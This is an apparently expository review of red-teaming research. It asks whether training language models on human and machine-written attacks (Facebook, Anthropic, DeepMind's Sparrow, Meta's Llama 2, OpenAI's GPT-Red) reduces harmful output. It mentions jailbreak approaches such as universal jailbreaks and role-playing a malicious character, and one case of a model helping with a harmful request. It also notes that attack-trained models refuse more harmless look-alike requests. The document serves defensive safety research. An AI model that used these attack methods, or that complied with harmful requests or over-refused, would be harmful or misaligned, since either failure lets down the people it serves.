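The developer also needs new attacks to test the retrained model. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), fine-tuning a small Llama 2 model on machine-written attacks cut the attacks' success rate from 92 to 0.3 per cent, according to one judge. The researchers then ran their attack generator on the fine-tuned model and expected further rounds to make it even more robust.

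OpenAI works in a similar way before a release, although its fixes can include changes to classifiers and policies as well as training. One attack initially bypassed GPT-5.6's safeguards often enough to complete 10 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test, but it completed none after OpenAI's fixes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model over several rounds. According to OpenAI, every round found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different prohibited requests, in cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

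Developers also have to check that a new model has not become vulnerable again to old attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company reran known jailbreaks on its next major model, it found no material decline in resistance to them. New searches found more jailbreaks, and the company added further protections. The process has no clear stopping point, so in practice developers probably stop when the model is due for release.

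### Multiplying a small number of human attacks

Training takes more attacks than people can easily write, so developers use language models to produce more. Bai and colleagues showed a model about ten good human-written messages at a time and had it write others like them. For RLHF, they had 369,000 of these machine-written prompts and 137,000 from their existing data, which included attacks and ordinary requests. Training was about as efficient on the machine-written prompts as on the existing ones, so they used both.

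A model can also reword existing attacks or change their details. A request to mock a colleague's baldness in a retirement card could become a request to mock a cousin's stammer in a wedding speech. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) used language models to paraphrase and expand messages from public datasets and human red teaming, and trained a safety classifier on the results.

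Developers can even start without any human attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* began with written rules about what to allow and what to block. A model without the usual safety training wrote requests on each subject in the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies to them. The developers then altered the examples in many ways for variety.

These methods add more examples more reliably than they add new ideas. Ten paraphrases of each of Anthropic's early attacks would mostly repeat what the 50 or so busiest crowdworkers had thought of. Small changes can also make a label wrong. For example, the same jokes would be harmless if the tester had asked for a verse about her own baldness. The new examples therefore need checking, and if a model checks them, its mistakes end up in the training data.

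OpenAI no longer considers human attacks sufficient for training. *GPT-Red* (July 2026), OpenAI's announcement of an automated attacker whose attacks it uses in training, called human red teaming "critical" for finding vulnerabilities. But it said that human red teaming cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety that training needs. Wallace and colleagues, who built the attacker, argue that existing collections of attacks from prompted models and real use are also too small, so a model can learn the particular patterns in them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

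It is hard to tell how much of today's safety training data comes from people. OpenAI lists "synthetic, production, and semi-synthetic examples" as the data for GPT-6 Astra's biology training, but gives no proportions. Production examples come from real use of its products, and some of the semi-synthetic ones may have started as human attacks. OpenAI names red-teaming prompts as one source of the tests for this training, but does not list them as a source of the training data.

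## Did models trained on human attacks become less harmful?

Models trained on human attacks mostly did become less harmful. Between 2020 and 2023, Facebook, Anthropic and DeepMind each trained systems on human attacks and measured how often attackers still got harmful replies. Facebook did so again after it was renamed Meta. All four projects reported an improvement. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from training on the attacks, because the developers usually changed several other things at the same time.

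A clean experiment would start with two identical models and train only one of them on human attacks. New attackers would then try to break both models, and other people would judge the replies, with neither group knowing which model was which. Each of the four projects met only some of these conditions. Their models are now obsolete, but later developers have built on their methods.

### Attackers improve with practice

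When Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke Facebook's chatbots in 2020, many of the workers started by swearing. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9 per cent of inoffensive ones. But existing filters already caught obvious profanity, so more examples were of little use for training. The researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects instead.

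They estimated the effect with a logistic regression, a statistical model in which each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). They accounted for which chatbot the worker was attacking and how much practice the worker had. Under the new instructions, the odds that a worker's own message was offensive fell by about 30 per cent. The odds that the worker marked the chatbot's reply as offensive about doubled (the coefficient was 0.70, and e^0.70 is about 2.0). But when other people judged the replies afterwards, the odds had risen by only about 21 per cent. Much of the apparent doubling may therefore have come from workers applying a stricter standard.

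Workers also got better with practice. By the outside judges' ratings, each further message in a conversation raised the odds of an offensive reply by about 15 per cent, which compounds to a factor of about 3.5 over nine messages. The researchers thought workers were finding the weaknesses of the particular chatbot in front of them. Each task a worker completed raised the odds by about another 4 per cent. Workers who went on to do many tasks had also been more successful than others on their first.

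This makes it risky to compare models that people attacked at different times. During data collection, 29.4 per cent of the unfiltered chatbot's replies were offensive, compared with 9.9 per cent when an ordinary safety classifier filtered them. Xu and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from such figures, because the attackers' skill and experience varied during the project. They therefore compared the models on a fixed test.

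### Facebook's filter

The test used 180 conversations from the same collection, 30 with each of six chatbots. Every system continued the same conversations, and three people judged whether its reply was acceptable. Xu and colleagues judged only the last reply in each conversation, according to the project's published instructions.

The researchers mainly compared filters placed around one chatbot. They also counted how often each filter made the system change the subject during normal conversations.

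| Filter around the chatbot | Acceptable replies on the attack test | Changes of subject in normal chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Older filter from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| Ordinary filter | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Ordinary filter plus a filter for sensitive topics | 92.2% | 8.0% |
| Filter trained on the new attacks | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| Attack-trained filter plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

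Out of 180 replies, 81 were unacceptable with no filter, 23 with the ordinary filter and 10 with the filter trained on the new attacks. Most of the improvement came from having any filter. Training on the new attacks prevented another 13 unacceptable replies, or about 7 percentage points. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the 95 per cent interval for this gain would run from about 1 to 13 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

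Combined with the ordinary filter, a filter for sensitive topics such as politics, religion and drugs left 14 unacceptable replies, only four more than the attack-trained filter did. But it changed the subject in 8 per cent of normal replies, compared with 0.3 per cent for the attack-trained filter. A developer could therefore get most of the protection without the new attacks by being much more cautious. The attacks seem mainly to have made the filter better at blocking bad exchanges while leaving normal ones alone. People who compared conversations also found the chatbot about as engaging with the attack-trained filter as with no filter.

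However, the "ordinary" filter's training data also included about 16,000 messages that people had written to fool a classifier in earlier work by Dinan and colleagues. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding attacks on chatbots to older attacks on classifiers. A filter trained without any attacks might have done worse than 87.2 per cent.

The attack-trained filter was also more than twice the size of the ordinary one, but this probably made little difference. Xu and colleagues tested the filters directly on held-out messages from the attack conversations, using the F1 score, which combines the share of offensive messages a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The ordinary filter scored 61.0 out of 100 and a larger version scored 60.7, while the attack-trained filter scored 80.8.

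When the researchers cut its training examples down to single messages, without the preceding conversation, it still scored 78.3. This result doesn't fully support their conclusion that the adversarial nature of the data mattered most. Even the shortened examples came from conversations with chatbots, whereas people had written all of the older labelled data to or about each other. Some of the gain may have come from exposure to chatbot language, which friendly conversations could also have provided.

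The bigger problem is that the training and test conversations were collected the same way, with the same instructions and the same kind of worker. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, the later conference version of the study, that the attack-trained classifier was the only one trained on data so close to the test. On three older test sets of human-written messages, it did only about as well as the ordinary classifiers.

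The test was also harder on the ordinary filter than on the new one. Sixty of the 180 conversations came from people trying to get past a chatbot's ordinary filter, and none came from people trying to get past the new one. A fairer test would have let people attack the new filter for a while to find its weaknesses. Some of these were easy to find. In one test conversation, a mild question about countries led the chatbot to say that it hated living in the United States, and the new filter let the reply through.

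The 2021 paper adds a second test, using 180 toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions that were not written to attack a chatbot. Every filtered system replied acceptably 97.8 to 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68.3 per cent for the best standard unfiltered chatbot. An ordinary filter was apparently enough for plain abuse, and training on the new attacks helped mainly against other attacks.

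These results are for a filter. Xu and colleagues also trained chatbots to be safe without a filter, using the ordinary classifiers' labels, and the best of them reached 78.3 per cent on the attack test. Later projects took up the question of whether a chat model itself becomes safer by learning from attacks.

### Anthropic's live attacks on twelve models

Ganguli and colleagues had their crowdworkers attack twelve models in live conversation, which removes the main weakness of a fixed test. There were three sizes, with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each size came in four types:

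- a plain language model, which saw one example of a conversation so that it would behave like an assistant
- a prompted model, which saw 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- the prompted model with rejection sampling
- the prompted model after RLHF, with the same preference model

The researchers had trained the preference model to judge harmfulness using attacks on the largest prompted model. They assigned workers to models at random, without telling them which one they had. After each conversation, usually of up to four turns, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Overall, they reported succeeding about 35 per cent of the time.

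The researchers also scored each of the assistant's replies with the preference model, and used the lowest score in each conversation to measure how bad the worst reply was. The two measures agreed for some defences but not others.

| Defence | Attackers' own ratings | Preference model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 14 examples | No visible benefit over the plain model | Little or no benefit |
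| Rejection sampling | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, level with RLHF at the largest size |
| RLHF | No clear trend with size | Harder to attack as the model grew |

The paper's best-known result is that RLHF models became harder to attack with size, while the other types did not. This result deserves less weight than it usually gets, because it depends on the preference model's scores, and RLHF trains a model to raise those scores. Ganguli and colleagues point this out in a footnote. A larger model may be better at giving harmless replies, or only better at giving replies that the preference model scores highly. The experiment also paired each chat model with a preference model of its own size, so the trend could partly reflect better training from larger preference models.

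Attackers' own ratings avoid this circularity, and they showed no clear trend with size. But people agreed only modestly when they rated the same attacks. The researchers had three other people review 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Attackers evidently saw their own attacks somewhat differently from people who only read them.

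Random disagreement would mostly average out over the thousand or more attacks on each model, so it is unlikely to have hidden a strong trend by itself. A shift in attackers' standards could have hidden one. An attacker who has met three polite refusals may count a mild lapse on the fourth turn as a success, but count the same reply from a cruder model as a failure. Neither measure is enough to determine whether larger RLHF models were safer.

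The evidence for rejection sampling is better. The same prompted model wrote the replies with and without it, and rejection sampling only added a preference model to choose which ones the attacker saw. Attackers reported less success, and nobody had trained the system to lower their ratings. This is good evidence that what the preference model had learned from people made the assistant harder to attack. It doesn't show that those people had to be attackers, because the experiment included no preference model trained on harmful replies from ordinary conversations. The preference model had also learned about helpfulness from other data.

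Ganguli and colleagues thought that rejection sampling often succeeded because the assistant avoided the subject instead of handling it well. This was an impression from reading the conversations, and they did not measure it. An assistant that evades questions gives attackers little they can use, but it may also be unhelpful to other users.

The prompt's failure was a surprise because, in Anthropic's earlier work, the same prompt had made models less toxic on a static test set, especially at the largest size. Live attackers found the prompted models no harder to attack than the plain ones. The researchers suggested that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than conversations with people who wanted the model to fail. A company that had relied on the static test would have released a defence that made no noticeable difference to an attacker. This is also a reason to be careful with Facebook's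 94.4 per cent, which came from conversations that could not adapt to the system under test.

### The same few attackers

A few dozen workers made most of Anthropic's attacks, so one or two unusually skilled people could have made a model look weak. Ganguli and colleagues checked for this with a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline, and their main results held. The statistical model also adjusted for how harmful the worker's stated plan was and which labour platform the worker came from.

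This check doesn't account for the same pool of people having both supplied the training data and tested the result. If a prolific worker favoured one kind of attack, the preference model probably saw many examples of it. The trained models might then have resisted that worker while remaining vulnerable to an outsider who attacked differently. Anthropic's own staff were outsiders in this sense, and they got the RLHF model to produce offensive text by having it play a malicious character. The reported results don't show how the training affected the models' responses to this kind of attack, or to requests for malicious code, which the workers never made.

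Practice, on the other hand, may have made the improvement look smaller than it was. The researchers could build the preference model only after workers had attacked the prompted model many times, so some of the people who later attacked the trained models had probably become better at it, as Facebook's workers did.

Some of the successful attacks were also less harmful than they looked. In one group of 916 attacks, workers tried to obtain people's private details, such as addresses and identity numbers. The researchers checked the replies and found that some of the details were made up. They could not easily verify others, and they removed anything suspicious before publishing the data. An attacker who received a made-up address might reasonably have recorded a success, even though the reply exposed no one's private information.

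Even with the best defences, some conversations still went badly wrong and received very low scores. The average score can improve a good deal while such failures remain. In one published example, the RLHF model helped with a harmful request for several turns, partly with invented information, before it refused.

### Sparrow and its rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) defined failure more precisely than Anthropic, which had let attackers decide what was harmful. They wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind research assistant that answered questions and could search the web. The rules included not making threats and not giving financial advice. A participant saw one rule, tried to lead Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged whether it had.

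In tests on 18 of the rules, participants got Sparrow to break a rule in 8 per cent of conversations. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original model broke the rules roughly three times as often, which implies a rate of about a quarter. The original was a 70-billion-parameter language model with a prompt showing good behaviour. Sparrow had been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, could use search results, and generated eight replies from which two scoring models chose the best. The threefold improvement reflects all of these changes together, so the headline figures don't show how much the human attacks contributed.

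A smaller experiment by Glaese and colleagues comes closer to answering this question. They turned off the search function and the choice among eight replies, then trained several versions of the model with different rewards and different training conversations. When they rewarded only the replies people preferred, people liked the model much more, but it broke the rules more often, presumably because training a model to please people also makes it more likely to please those with bad intentions. Adding attacks to the training conversations reduced how often the model broke the rules, as did adding a penalty for breaking them. The version with both broke the rules least often, and people still clearly preferred it to the original.

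People wrote some of the attacks in the training conversations, and the rest came from a language model that the researchers had prompted to write hostile questions. The experiment didn't test the two kinds of attack separately, so most of the benefit could have come from the model's attacks.

The penalty is more informative about the human attacks, because it relied on a model that estimated whether a reply had broken a given rule, and that model was trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke violations. Comparing versions with and without the penalty therefore shows fairly directly what the human attacks and judgements achieved together. As at Anthropic, the comparison doesn't show whether judgements of ordinary conversations could have taught the model the same thing. Those conversations would have contained few violations, though, since the original model rarely used harmful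 language unless somebody provoked it.

Sparrow was no better than the earlier models at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, subtle slights against particular groups, and medical or legal advice. One possible reason is that the researchers had collected fewer attacks on these rules, to protect participants from upsetting material. If so, the pattern supports the idea that the attacks made the model less harmful, since it improved where it had more of them. But Glaese and colleagues also offered other explanations. Sparrow often found persuasive web pages to support a medical answer or even a stereotype. And many of the people who chose their preferred replies had never done the task about rules, so they may have rewarded replies that broke one.

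In a comparison of 1,078 conversations, people told to break one particular rule broke it more often than people told only to make the model do something harmful, even though the second group's instructions listed all the rules about harm. Few people in the second group thought of trying to get financial advice, for example. Judges also agreed more often about specific rules (0.53, against 0.37 for harm in general, on a scale like the one above). Sparrow's 8 per cent is therefore based on more consistent judgements than Anthropic's success ratings, but it covers only the failures that DeepMind had written rules against. At least 19 of the conversations with the general instruction produced harms that no rule covered.

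As Sparrow got better at following its rules, it also leaned more towards stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues tested it with questions about two people that didn't contain enough information to answer. On a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 is always stereotyped, its average score rose from 0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 after it. The main reason seemed to be that the trained model was less willing to say it didn't know. Attackers could not have noticed the change, because they judged one conversation at a time and the bias appeared only across many replies, none of which needed to break the rule against stereotypes.

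### Meta's failures per hour

An attack success rate depends on how much care attackers take with each attempt. For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta instead counted successful attacks per hour. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on the models, more than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including employees, contractors and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Meta repeated the exercise over several months, training each new model partly on the red teamers' findings and then having them attack it again.

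*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* counted how many prompts per person per hour, on average, drew a reply that broke Meta's safety guidelines. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of red teaming. The average time an attacker needed to find a failure therefore rose from about 33 minutes to about two hours and 13 minutes.

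This measure is useful because it reflects the effort an attacker has to make, and because the attackers could adapt to each new model. But it also depends on things other than safety. Longer replies take more time to read, so attackers get fewer chances per hour. Attackers may run out of ideas or lose interest, which would make the later models look safer, while practice would make them look less safe. The paper doesn't report how many people or hours the two figures are based on, or whether the same people took part in each round.

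Between rounds, Meta also trained the models on safe replies written by people, human comparisons between replies, and replies the model itself had written after a reminder to be responsible. Nobody attacked a version that had all the other improvements but had not been trained on human attacks, so the fourfold drop is good evidence that the whole process worked but weaker evidence about any one part.

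The red teamers' comments partly show what had changed. Early models often produced unsafe text without any sign that it was a problem. Somewhat later models warned that a request was inappropriate but answered it anyway. According to the paper, the latest models no longer did this. The developers learned from these comments about a specific failure that a falling average would not have revealed.

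Meta also tracked how many of the prompts that had worked on one model failed on the next. The average was 90 per cent. The developers had used data from those same exercises in training, so this figure is weaker evidence than the hourly rate, and it is perhaps more striking that one in ten of the old attacks still worked.

As at Anthropic, the models looked safer on a static test than against live attackers. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts that test for toxic statements about different groups, the 7-billion-parameter model produced toxic text 21.25 per cent of the time before safety training and 0.00 per cent afterwards. Red teamers attacking a model of the same size could still find a violation roughly every two hours. They were looking for many other harms besides toxic language, so the two results don't conflict, but the ToxiGen score would have been a poor predictor of how often the red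 teamers succeeded.

### Varying the amount of safety data

Meta ran a more controlled experiment. It trained six versions of a model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of its safety data. The full safety set had about 100,000 examples, largely human attempts to provoke the model. More safety data led to higher average safety scores, and the very worst scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

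A steady improvement with each addition is more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison. The additions very likely caused the improvement, since the versions differed in no other way. In a related test, Meta compared a model given adversarial prompts during RLHF with one that was not. Again, the safety scores were higher with the additional data, and helpfulness did not noticeably decline.

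Meta scored the models in both experiments with its own safety reward model. This was a preference model trained on the same kind of human comparisons as the models it scored, so the results are open to the same objection as Anthropic's trend with size. Some of the improvement could reflect a closer match to the reward model's scoring, including any mistakes. If Meta had given the six versions to its red teamers, it would have come close to running the clean experiment. It would still have needed another version trained on 100,000 extra ordinary examples to show that the attacks, and not just the additional training, were responsible.

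Outside researchers later tested the released models without relying on Meta's reward model. *HarmBench* (2024) compared many kinds of attack on many models. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded between 2.5 and 6.8 per cent of the time against the three sizes of Llama 2, and about 61 per cent of the time against two versions of Vicuna, another openly available chat model. Against Llama 2, the jailbreaks worked no more often than asking directly for the harmful material, which succeeded between 2.5 and 9.9 per cent of the time.

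This supports Meta's claim that its models had become hard for people to attack, although Llama 2 and Vicuna differed in much more than their exposure to human attacks. But that protection had limits, since the strongest automated attack in the same comparison succeeded against Llama 2 between 58 and 68 per cent of the time.

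## Do the attacks help more than the same amount of ordinary data?

Training on attacks prepares a model for further attacks better than training on the same amount of ordinary data. Small collections of attacks usually help less than ordinary data on ordinary inputs. The most direct evidence comes from three controlled studies published between 2019 and 2021, only one of which concerned offensive language.

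### What a fair comparison needs

A model may improve after training on attacks because it saw more examples, or because any further training would have helped, rather than because the examples were attacks.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama 3 models on attacks from a public collection. On the smaller model, the attack success rate fell from 20.1 to about 1 per cent. Training another copy on the same number of harmless requests also lowered the rate, to 11.8 per cent. Without this control, the whole 19-point drop would have seemed to come from the attacks, although harmless data alone produced a drop of 8 points. On the larger model, harmless data didn't help (the rate went from 11.5 to 12.8 per cent), so the error from leaving out the control can vary a lot between models.

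In a fair comparison, researchers would train two copies of one model, each on a different set of data. The sets should differ only in whether the writers were trying to make a model fail. They should be the same size and cover the same subjects. The same kind of people should write both, and the researchers should check both to the same standard.

The result also depends on the test. Each copy has an advantage on held-out data from its own source, whether attacks or ordinary data, because that data resembles what it was trained on. Facebook's attack-trained chatbot filter had this advantage on held-out attacks. The best test is one that neither group of writers helped write.

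"Ordinary data" can mean everyday conversations, in which harmful exchanges are rare, or harmful messages that people wrote without trying to make a model fail. The second is a tougher comparison because it also gives the model many examples of harm.

### Three thousand messages each way

Dinan and colleagues made the tougher comparison in 2019. They started with a classifier trained to spot offensive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Some crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would mark as safe. They had two tries at each message. Others wrote offensive messages without trying to fool the classifier. Each method produced 3,000 messages in three rounds of 1,000.

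After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far, and the next attackers had to get past both the new classifier and the original. They trained a parallel series of classifiers on the ordinary messages. They also trained both series on the Wikipedia comments and on safe messages from friendly chats, nine for every offensive one.

The researchers used the F1 score, calculated from precision (*P*), the share of flags that are correct, and recall (*R*), the share of offensive messages caught:

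F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is low if either measure is low, so a classifier can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Test | Original classifier | After 3,000 ordinary messages | After 3,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
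| Attacks from round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Attacks from round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| All attacks | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier has zero recall on the attacks because a message counted as an attack only if that classifier had marked it as safe. For the same reason, the classifier trained after round 1 scores zero on the attacks from round 2. The rise from 0 to 67.6 therefore greatly exaggerates the benefit of training on the attacks. Training on ordinary messages alone raised the score to 41.8, so the remaining gap of about 26 points is the fairer measure of that benefit.

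On ordinary messages, the attack-trained classifier scored lower only because it raised more false alarms. The test had 300 offensive messages and 2,700 safe ones. The published precision and recall imply that the attack-trained classifier caught 275 of the offensive messages and wrongly flagged about 82 of the safe ones, while the classifier trained on ordinary messages caught 256 and wrongly flagged about 26. The attack-trained classifier might be the better choice for a children's website, but most other services would probably be better served by the one trained on ordinary messages.

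The false alarms may have occurred because the attacks looked innocent. In samples of 100 messages, 13 of the ordinary ones contained profanity and none of the attacks did. The attackers relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. A classifier that learns to catch such messages may well also flag harmless ones that resemble them.

The two kinds of data were about equally useful on ordinary messages at first. After two rounds, the classifier trained on attacks scored 85.3 and the one trained on ordinary messages scored 85.8. A third round lowered the first classifier's score to 83.7 and raised the second's to 88.0. Dinan and colleagues thought the attack-trained classifier had probably become too specialised in attacks.

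The results support the researchers' claim that models need adversarial data, at least for attacks like the ones they collected, since the test attacks came from the same rounds as the training attacks. The retrained classifiers were also harder to beat. Attackers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. But nobody attacked the classifiers trained on ordinary messages, which might also have become harder to beat.

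### Assigning the writers at random

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a stricter experiment on reading comprehension, in which models picked out the words in a short passage that answered a question. They randomly assigned crowdworkers either to write questions that would fool a model (BERT or ELECTRA) or to write questions with no model to fool.

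All three groups worked from the same passages and earned 75 cents for five questions. Attackers earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. The bonus made total pay unequal, but it was part of the method being tested.

The researchers also built three training sets matched passage by passage. If two of an attacker's five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into the first set, two picked at random from the same five went into the second, and two from an ordinary writer went into the third. Each set held about 11,300 questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa, another model, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

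| Training questions | Attacks from an earlier study | DROP (arithmetic) | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | NewsQA (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 24.4% | 66.4% | 44.0% |
| Random sample of attackers' questions | 21.3% | 38.1% | 65.4% | 39.5% |
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 21.9% | 34.1% | 60.0% | 33.8% |

Other researchers had collected three sets of attacks on question-answering models. RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher on these sets after training on successful attacks than after training on ordinary questions, though the paper's results table implies a 10-point difference on one of them. This is stronger evidence than Dinan and colleagues had, because the test questions weren't written by the people who wrote either set of training questions.

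Models usually did worse on 12 outside datasets after training on attacks than after training on ordinary questions. Most of these datasets were not written to fool a model. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions, and by more than 10 points on six. DROP was an exception, but its questions were written to fool a model and required arithmetic, which the attackers in this study had also favoured.

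The random sample, which mixed successful and failed attempts, prepared RoBERTa for other attacks about as well as the successful attacks alone did, and it hurt performance on ordinary questions much less. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. If that also holds for red teaming, a developer that trains only on successful attacks is discarding useful data.

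Mixing attacks with existing questions also helped. When the researchers added 23,100 existing questions to each training set, RoBERTa trained on the random sample of attackers' questions did almost as well on SQuAD as RoBERTa trained on ordinary ones (65.3 against 66.6 per cent), and it kept an advantage of about 8 points on the attacks in the table. ELECTRA lost its advantage on attacks.

### Why attackers can narrow the data

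Attackers look for questions that the current model answers badly. In comparable samples, 148 questions from ordinary writers began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so attackers had little reason to ask about them. A model trained on the successful attacks was therefore trained on few questions about dates, although ordinary users often ask them.

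The same could easily happen with harmful output. Suppose an office assistant refuses to write cruel emails but will write cruel verses for retirement cards. Attackers who want to succeed will keep asking for verses. Training on a thousand such transcripts may stop the assistant from writing the verses but teach it much less about other ways it could humiliate someone.

Retraining the assistant forces attackers to look for new weaknesses. Once it refuses to write harmful verses, for example, they may try speeches. Each batch of attacks may be narrow, but together the batches cover more and more of what the assistant gets wrong. If the developer never updates the model, attackers can keep using the same weakness. One or two rounds of attacks and retraining may therefore be a poor guide to what many rounds would achieve.

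### Twenty rounds with a changing target

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this idea over 20 rounds. Crowdworkers read one of ten passages and wrote statements that either followed from it or did not. One group tried to fool a model that had to tell which statements followed, and the researchers retrained that model after every round. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third had no model to fool. Nobody worked in more than one group. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which roughly 7,000 to 7,700 passed checks by other workers.

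For the main test, the researchers and five other experts wrote 1,000 statements about the same passages without a model to fool, and later removed 21 ambiguous ones. Ordinary data gave the best results over the first four rounds but soon stopped adding much. By the end, the model trained on attacks against the changing target was right 84.4 per cent of the time. It made 26 per cent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was right about 79 per cent of the time. The model trained on attacks against the unchanging target scored between the two.

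The data partly fit the explanation about narrowing. Attacks on the changing model were the most varied, though the differences were modest. They scored 39.5 for similarity to the closest other statement in the same set, compared with 41.2 for ordinary statements and 41.9 for attacks on the unchanging model. They were also longer and more complex, which could explain some of the benefit too.

The advantage did not extend to two outside datasets, where all three final models did about as well as the model the researchers had started with. Wallace and colleagues therefore showed that many rounds of attacks can beat ordinary data on a test that isn't adversarial, but only for new statements about passages the model had trained on. Their results don't contradict Kaushik and colleagues' finding that adversarial data gave no clear benefit on outside datasets.

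Some of the benefit was also specific to the model that people had attacked. When the researchers trained a different, newer model on the same sets of data, it was right 85.8 per cent of the time with attacks on the changing target and 83.1 per cent with ordinary data, so it made 16 per cent fewer errors with the attacks. Attacks collected against one model can apparently still help its successor, though perhaps less.

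Each attack cost about twice as much as an ordinary statement because it took longer to write and check. The researchers still considered attacks better value in the long run, since adding more ordinary data had almost stopped helping. Based on these results, ordinary data is the better choice for a developer that can afford only a few rounds, because it was cheaper and more effective at that stage.

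### How far the results apply to harmful output

Kaushik's and Wallace's teams studied comprehension, not harm, and Dinan's team studied only how to detect offensive language. All three teams used models far smaller and less capable than today's chat assistants. The exact figures from these studies are therefore a poor guide to how much a current chat model would gain from training on attacks.

Attacks may be more valuable for preventing harm than for teaching comprehension. Almost any ordinary question gives a model some practice at reading, but most ordinary conversations contain no harm to learn from. However, a developer can also collect harmful requests without attackers, by asking people to write them without trying to defeat a model.

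Success on adversarial tests also matters more for a chat assistant than for a reading system, because some users try hard to get harmful output from an assistant, while hardly anyone sets trick questions for a reading system in everyday use. A developer might therefore accept somewhat worse performance on ordinary requests in return for better resistance to attacks.

The explanation for narrowing probably applies to both kinds of work, because attackers who want to succeed have a reason to repeat whatever works, whether they want the model to produce a wrong date or a cruel verse.

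### Comparisons on newer models

Recent experiments on harmful output mostly use attacks written by models. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots and had language models apply them to direct harmful requests. It then fine-tuned copies of a Llama 2 model on different parts of the resulting data. For each kind of request, direct or disguised with these tactics, the data included 50,000 harmful examples and 50,000 harmless ones that looked similar. The table shows the attack success rates.

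| Safety data | Direct harmful requests | Held-out machine-written attacks | Human-written jailbreaks from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Direct requests | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Attacks | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

As in the earlier studies, each kind of data worked best on tests of the same kind. The last column is more informative because the jailbreaks came from a different source. Training on attacks reduced the jailbreaks' success much more than training on direct requests did, which is good evidence that the adversarial element itself helped. But the model trained only on attacks complied with about a fifth of the direct harmful requests, so simpler examples were still needed. The model trained on both did well on all three tests, but it also had twice as much safety data.

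Gupta and colleagues, who used attacks from the same collection, tested whether it helps to concentrate on a model's own weak spots. They had each model answer every attack 64 times and kept the attacks that sometimes worked. They then trained one copy of each model on the half that worked most often and another on a random half, mixing in harmless requests that looked like attacks. For the larger model, the attack success rate was 5.1 per cent after training on the half that worked most often and 7.9 per cent after training on the random half. For the smaller model, the rates were 3.4 and 6.8 per cent.

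The copies trained on the hardest attacks also refused more of the harmless look-alikes. Similarly, Kaushik and colleagues found in 2021 that training only on questions that had fooled a model led to worse ordinary performance than training on a random sample of the attackers' questions.

Newer work also supports updating the target. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained a safety classifier on automated attacks that evolved along with it. It caught an average of 95.0 per cent of harmful prompts across nine sets of tests, more than any of the other classifiers they tried, which were trained on fixed datasets. The comparison was not controlled, though, because the new classifier was an existing one given extra training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a chat model trained against an attacker that kept adapting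 became 17 per cent more robust than one trained against a static attacker. An attacker trained without an adapting opponent repeated a narrow range of attacks.

Besides changing one model over time, attacking several models at once may keep attacks varied. In OpenAI's work on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that training an automated attacker this way made its attacks more diverse.

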